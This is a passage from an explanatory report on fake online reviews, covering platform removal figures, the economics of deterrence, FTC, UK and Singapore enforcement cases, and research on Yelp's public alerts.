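|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | More than 200 million | Suspected fakes |
| Amazon, 2024 | More than 275 million | Suspected fakes |
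| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | Suspected fakes |
| Google Maps, 2025 | More than 292 million | Reviews that broke any of its rules |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | 4.5 million | Reviews it judged fake |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million of 70 million | Reviews it judged fake |

Amazon gave a number for 2024, but its report on 2025 is too vague to show whether the total rose or fell. Google's figure includes honest reviews that broke some other rule, such as a ban on offensive language. One spammer can also inflate a count by submitting a million crude reviews that never had a chance of appearing. These would matter less to shoppers than a few thousand convincing reviews that the platform missed and therefore didn't count.

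Trustpilot's figures are the most useful because they include the number of submissions. The company removed 11 percent of reviews in 2025, whereas Lerman and colleagues cite about 6 percent for earlier years. Fraud may have increased, perhaps because AI made fakes cheaper to produce, but better detection could also explain the whole increase in removals. If 12 percent of reviews were fake throughout and Trustpilot never removed an honest one, it would remove 6 percent of reviews by catching half of the fakes and 11 percent by catching 92 percent of them.

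The number of fake reviews a platform removes depends partly on how well it detects them. TechInformed reports that Trustpilot attributed a 53 percent rise in automatic removals in 2024 to its improved systems. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), software accounted for 91 percent of the removals in 2025, and more than 200 specialists handled complex cases. The 91 percent is a share of the fakes Trustpilot found, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

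A tester who posts fake reviews knows they are fake and can count how many survive. The consumer organisation Which? did this on a small scale when it signed up with brokers who sell Google reviews. Google said it scanned every review before publication, but fake reviews still appeared. If a larger test bought 200 reviews and 120 were still up after a month, that would imply that the platform catches 40 percent of reviews of that kind. The tester could also ask genuine customers to post honest reviews and count how many disappear. With both rates, outsiders could begin to estimate fraud from a platform's removal count.

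## Do laws, penalties and public warnings reduce manipulation?

If a platform only deletes the fake reviews it finds, a seller who buys them risks losing little more than what they paid. A penalty increases the possible loss, but it deters only sellers who think they might have to pay it.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

In the earlier example of a $25 product, a fake review costs the seller $19.40 and a genuine sale earns $8. Suppose the seller buys 50 reviews and each one brings in five extra sales. The profit is

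50 × (5 × $8 − $19.40) = $1,030

A seller who cares only about money will go ahead unless

chance of getting caught × penalty > $1,030

Platforms penalised 2.2 percent of the sellers in the Chinese brushing markets that Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed about $47,000 to deter sellers. If platforms caught 10 percent of sellers, $10,300 would be enough.

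A fine deters a seller only up to the amount the seller can pay. If everything the seller owns is worth $5,000, a $1 million fine deters no more than a $5,000 fine, and the chance of getting caught has to be above 20 percent for either to work.

### The American rule

Since October 21, 2024, a rule from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has barred businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule also covers reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection, supposedly independent review sites that a company controls, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake signs of influence on social media.

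FTC staff have published answers to questions about the rule. A seller who offers a refund for a five-star review, as in the Facebook groups, breaks the rule even if the reviewer discloses the deal. Brokers who sell fake reviews are also liable, but the shoppers who take the money are not. Sellers may give away products in return for honest reviews as long as they don't suggest that the review must be positive. A restaurant that offers a $5 coupon to customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit" breaks the rule because the wording implies that the review must be positive.

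A business that buys reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were false. It can't ignore obvious warning signs, such as reviews that describe the wrong product or appear before anyone could have tried the product, but it doesn't have to investigate every review. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations.

Under the rule, shops that merely host reviews are not liable for other people's fakes and don't have to look for them, so their incentive to remove fakes remains weak. Honest competitors can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the government.

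The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The maximum normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown left it without the necessary price data. If a court counted each of the 50 reviews in the example as a violation, the seller could owe up to $2.65 million. A chance of about 1 in 2,600 of owing that much would be enough to deter a seller who could pay it.

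### Who has faced the FTC

Up to December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the Consumer Review Rule in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). On December 22 it announced warning letters to ten companies (Kelley Drye, *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*). The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives recipients five business days to explain how they will comply.

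In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements for children, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. In May, the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service on the FTC's behalf. The FTC says the company posted invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers.

| Company | Alleged misconduct with reviews | Other alleged misconduct | Result |
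|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave | Testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it | False claims about what customers would earn | A settlement that bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and credit repair programmes |
| TruHeight | Reviews by employees; free or discounted products for five-star reviews | Unsupported claims that its supplements make children taller | A $4 million judgment, of which it has to pay $750,000 |
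| Premium Home Service | Invented and purchased reviews | Thousands of listings for local repair firms that didn't exist | A lawsuit that seeks civil penalties |

In each case, the reviews supported a larger deception. A seller with an ordinary kettle and 50 bought reviews is much less likely to attract the FTC's attention. If 10,000 businesses buy reviews for American customers and the FTC sues three of them in a year, each has a 0.03 percent chance of being sued. Even with a penalty of $2.65 million, the expected cost is about $800, less than the $1,030 profit. The 10,000 figure is a guess, but Xu and colleagues found more than that in five brushing markets.

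Payments can also be far below the maximum. The FTC suspended most of TruHeight's judgment because the company and its owners couldn't pay. The $750,000 payment comes to $250 per fake review if there were 3,000 of them, and it also settles the claims about children's height. Much of the conduct probably took place before the rule existed, since the FTC describes reviews that were on the website until at least November 2024.

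A much larger settlement came on November 24, 2026. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the order prohibits the clothing retailer Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Suppression can distort a rating as much as fake praise does. A product with 80 five-star and 20 one-star reviews averages 4.2 stars, and hiding half of the one-star reviews raises the average to about 4.6. Shein didn't admit liability. The payment also covers allegations about delivery times and the origin of Shein's cotton, so it's a poor guide to what misleading reviews alone would cost a company.

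In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr from offering a service that generates reviews, because subscribers could use its AI writing assistant to produce false ones. Mondaq reports that the agency later set the order aside, concluding that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The review rule still covers anyone who sells fake reviews, whether a person or a program writes them.

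### Britain puts a duty on platforms

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and paid reviews that don't disclose the payment. It also bans services that help businesses obtain such reviews. Unlike the American rule, it requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. These provisions took effect in April 2025.

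The CMA had already been investigating Google and Amazon under older law. In January 2025, Google promised to do more to detect fake reviews and to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that used them. In June, Amazon made similar promises about detection and sanctions, and also agreed to tackle sellers who attach one product's good reviews to another.

By October 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. Five of them concern reviews, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). They involve the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo, the funeral provider Dignity, the delivery service Just Eat and the food company Pasta Evangelists. All five were still open, so none of the £11.8 million in fines the CMA had imposed since April came from them. Cochrane, who runs consumer protection at the CMA, warns that a business can break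 the law without paying anyone, for example by asking its staff to write reviews.

The duty on platforms matters because a platform can affect thousands of sellers at once. But "reasonable and proportionate" is a flexible standard, and all five cases are still open, so companies can't yet tell from the CMA's decisions how much detection it will require.

### A broker's customer list

Singapore's competition and consumer authority investigated one supplier of fake reviews, Julian Tung, and found about 100 business customers, including hair salons, restaurants and funeral companies. Tung charged between $139 and $219 for a package. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes the case, which the authority announced on September 30.

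Tung used generative AI to write the reviews, varying their style and adding local details and small mistakes. An online dashboard drew on a customer's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews to produce new ones with plausible details. Some described initial doubts followed by a good experience. Customers could edit the drafts, and people recruited on Telegram then posted them for money. Tung also promised to replace reviews that a platform removed, up to 30 percent of the order.

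In the first phase, the authority dealt with Tung and 47 businesses. Forty-five of the businesses admitted buying reviews and promised to stop, find and remove the fakes, and publish an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The other two refused the authority's terms and remain under investigation. Tung admitted his part and promised to close the service.

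The sanctions are mild, but the case shows that investigating brokers can raise the chance of catching businesses that buy fake reviews. A business that posts its own fake reviews is noticed only if it makes a mistake, while one that uses a broker can also be exposed through the broker's records or other customers. One successful investigation can identify all of a broker's customers. Sellers who recruit reviewers themselves leave no such list, although researchers can watch the groups where they advertise.

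The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, an advocacy group, wants to make platforms do more of this work. In an October 2026 report for the group, Osborne proposes that regulators require review sites to detect and report fraud, and to ban offenders, lower their products in search results or warn customers. Social networks would have to block searches for review groups and check their advertisers more carefully. Ideally, Osborne would put the review sites' duties in a new federal fraud law. These proposals are not government policy. Canada's Competition Bureau is separately investigating whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, and has made no finding against the company.

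### Public warnings on Yelp

A platform can also punish a business by warning its customers. Yelp posts an alert on a business's page for 90 days when it catches someone buying reviews or finds a suspicious pattern, such as many positive reviews from one internet address. TripAdvisor uses a red badge for the same purpose. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani) compares the ratings of 4,963 businesses that received alerts on Yelp between 2012 and 2023 with those of about 150,000 others in a dataset that Yelp provides for research.

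The alerted businesses' ratings rose above the baseline almost four years before the alert, and two quarters before the alert they were 0.32 stars above it. The difference vanished when the alert appeared, and for the alerted businesses as a whole it didn't return over the next three years. But at the end of that period, the ratings of businesses flagged for suspicious patterns were again about 0.1 stars above the baseline, so a few may have gone back to cheating.

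The ratings may have fallen for reasons other than the alert itself. When Yelp issues an alert, it also removes the fake reviews from the business's average, and the owner learns that Yelp is watching. Quiet removal with a private warning might have had the same effect. Some owners might have stopped buying reviews anyway, as most sellers on Amazon did after a short campaign. Ratings also fell only to the baseline, so the businesses lost an unfair advantage but didn't clearly end up worse off than if they had never cheated.

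An experiment by the same researchers better isolates the alert's effect. They showed 303 people the same Yelp page for a café, with an alert added for about half of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's interest in going there averaged 4.84 without the alert and 4.26 with it. The share who chose to read any reviews was 78 percent without the alert and 65 percent with it.

Yelp's own reputation improved, with agreement that the company protects its users and is open with them rising from 4.48 to 5.17. People who saw no alert had no evidence that Yelp was doing anything, which makes the increase less surprising. The questions didn't measure whether people trusted the ratings of other businesses, which determines how much honest sellers lose from mistrust.

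### Do alerts improve later reviews?

Watson and colleagues also report that people who see an alert write better reviews afterwards. They followed 26,999 Yelp users who had reviewed a business while its alert was up, and compared them with 50,000 others. After the alert, the first group's reviews were about one word longer than expected, on an average of 141. They also received about a third more "useful" votes, adjusted for the age of the review.

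The extra word is too small a change to matter much to readers. The effect on votes is larger, but it could have another cause. Users who had seen alerts had written more reviews (57 each, compared with 45), and active reviewers may gain followers, and therefore votes, faster. The analysis accounts for constant differences between users but not for differences in how fast their followings grow.

In a related experiment, 599 people watched a breathing exercise and reviewed it. Those who had first read an article about fake reviews wrote three more words, on an average of 38, than those who had read about a toy craze. But the fake-review article's headline mentioned calls for honest feedback, which alone may have prompted the longer reviews. Longer reviews also don't correct a recommender that learns only from star ratings.

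### Warnings, quiet removal and framed businesses

Even without better wording, alerts have advantages over quiet removal because they warn people who are about to choose a business and they create a public record. Yelp's published list made the study possible, whereas Amazon's deletions leave outsiders to guess which sellers it caught.

Alerts could also mislead people who take a page without one as proof of honesty. Yelp can only warn about cheating it finds, so careful cheats would benefit. The researchers add that Yelp earns most of its money from advertising, and that an alert in a shop like Amazon might send customers to an honest seller on the same site or to a different shop. Amazon would lose revenue only in the second case, but that risk gives it a reason to prefer quiet removal.

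A rival can abuse alerts too. If an alert keeps away 5 percent of customers for 90 days, a restaurant with $1 million in annual sales loses about $12,000 in sales. That could deter an owner from buying reviews, but it also means a competitor could do real damage by buying a few hundred dollars' worth of easily detected fake five-star reviews for the restaurant and waiting for Yelp to notice. The same attack would achieve almost nothing if Yelp removed the reviews without posting an alert.

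Yelp writes in its alerts that "someone" offered payment or may be trying to inflate the rating, without identifying who. People in the café experiment still held the alert against the business. A platform could reduce the risk to framed businesses by hearing the owner's side first and issuing alerts only when it can trace a payment or an offer to the business. These safeguards would let some guilty businesses escape, especially when the only evidence is a pattern in the reviews. The American rule protects a framed business better, because the FTC has to show that the business itself wrote, bought or procured the reviews.

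### Has a law reduced the number of fake reviews?

Court orders and promises to regulators show how many businesses regulators have reached, but not whether other businesses now buy fewer reviews. The Yelp study measures ratings and concerns a platform's policy rather than a law.

Platforms' removal counts don't show whether these measures reduce manipulation either, because the counts can rise through better detection as well as more manipulation. So the increase in removals at Trustpilot in 2025, the first full year of the American rule, doesn't show that the rule failed.

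A better test would compare similar markets with different laws. Researchers could monitor public data, as Overgoor and colleagues did, and count apparent recruitment before and after October 2024 for Amazon's American store and for a store in a country whose law hadn't changed. If recruitment fell by 30 percent in the United States and 10 percent elsewhere, the rule might account for the difference, provided that sellers hadn't moved to private groups where researchers couldn't count them.

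### False clicks and false credit records

The American review rule covers only a small part of advertising. Its ban on fake signs of social media influence covers buying and selling bot-generated followers and views, as Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) explains. False clicks on search advertisements fall under general fraud law, such as the federal ban on wire fraud, and under contracts between advertising companies and publishers.

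Lending has older and stricter rules. Lying to a federally insured bank to influence a loan is a federal crime in the United States. The Fair Credit Reporting Act prohibits lenders from giving credit bureaus information they know is wrong. The Credit Repair Organizations Act bars anyone from advising borrowers to mislead lenders about their creditworthiness. The FTC's *GrowthCave Complaint* alleges violations of that Act and of the review rule.

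These laws mainly target false statements, so they apply most easily to a borrower who forges a payslip or an employee who deletes a customer's debts from an application. A merchant who asks customers to pay in cash may break the loan contract without telling the lender anything false. A bank that gives a good customer a mediocre rating can defend it as an opinion.
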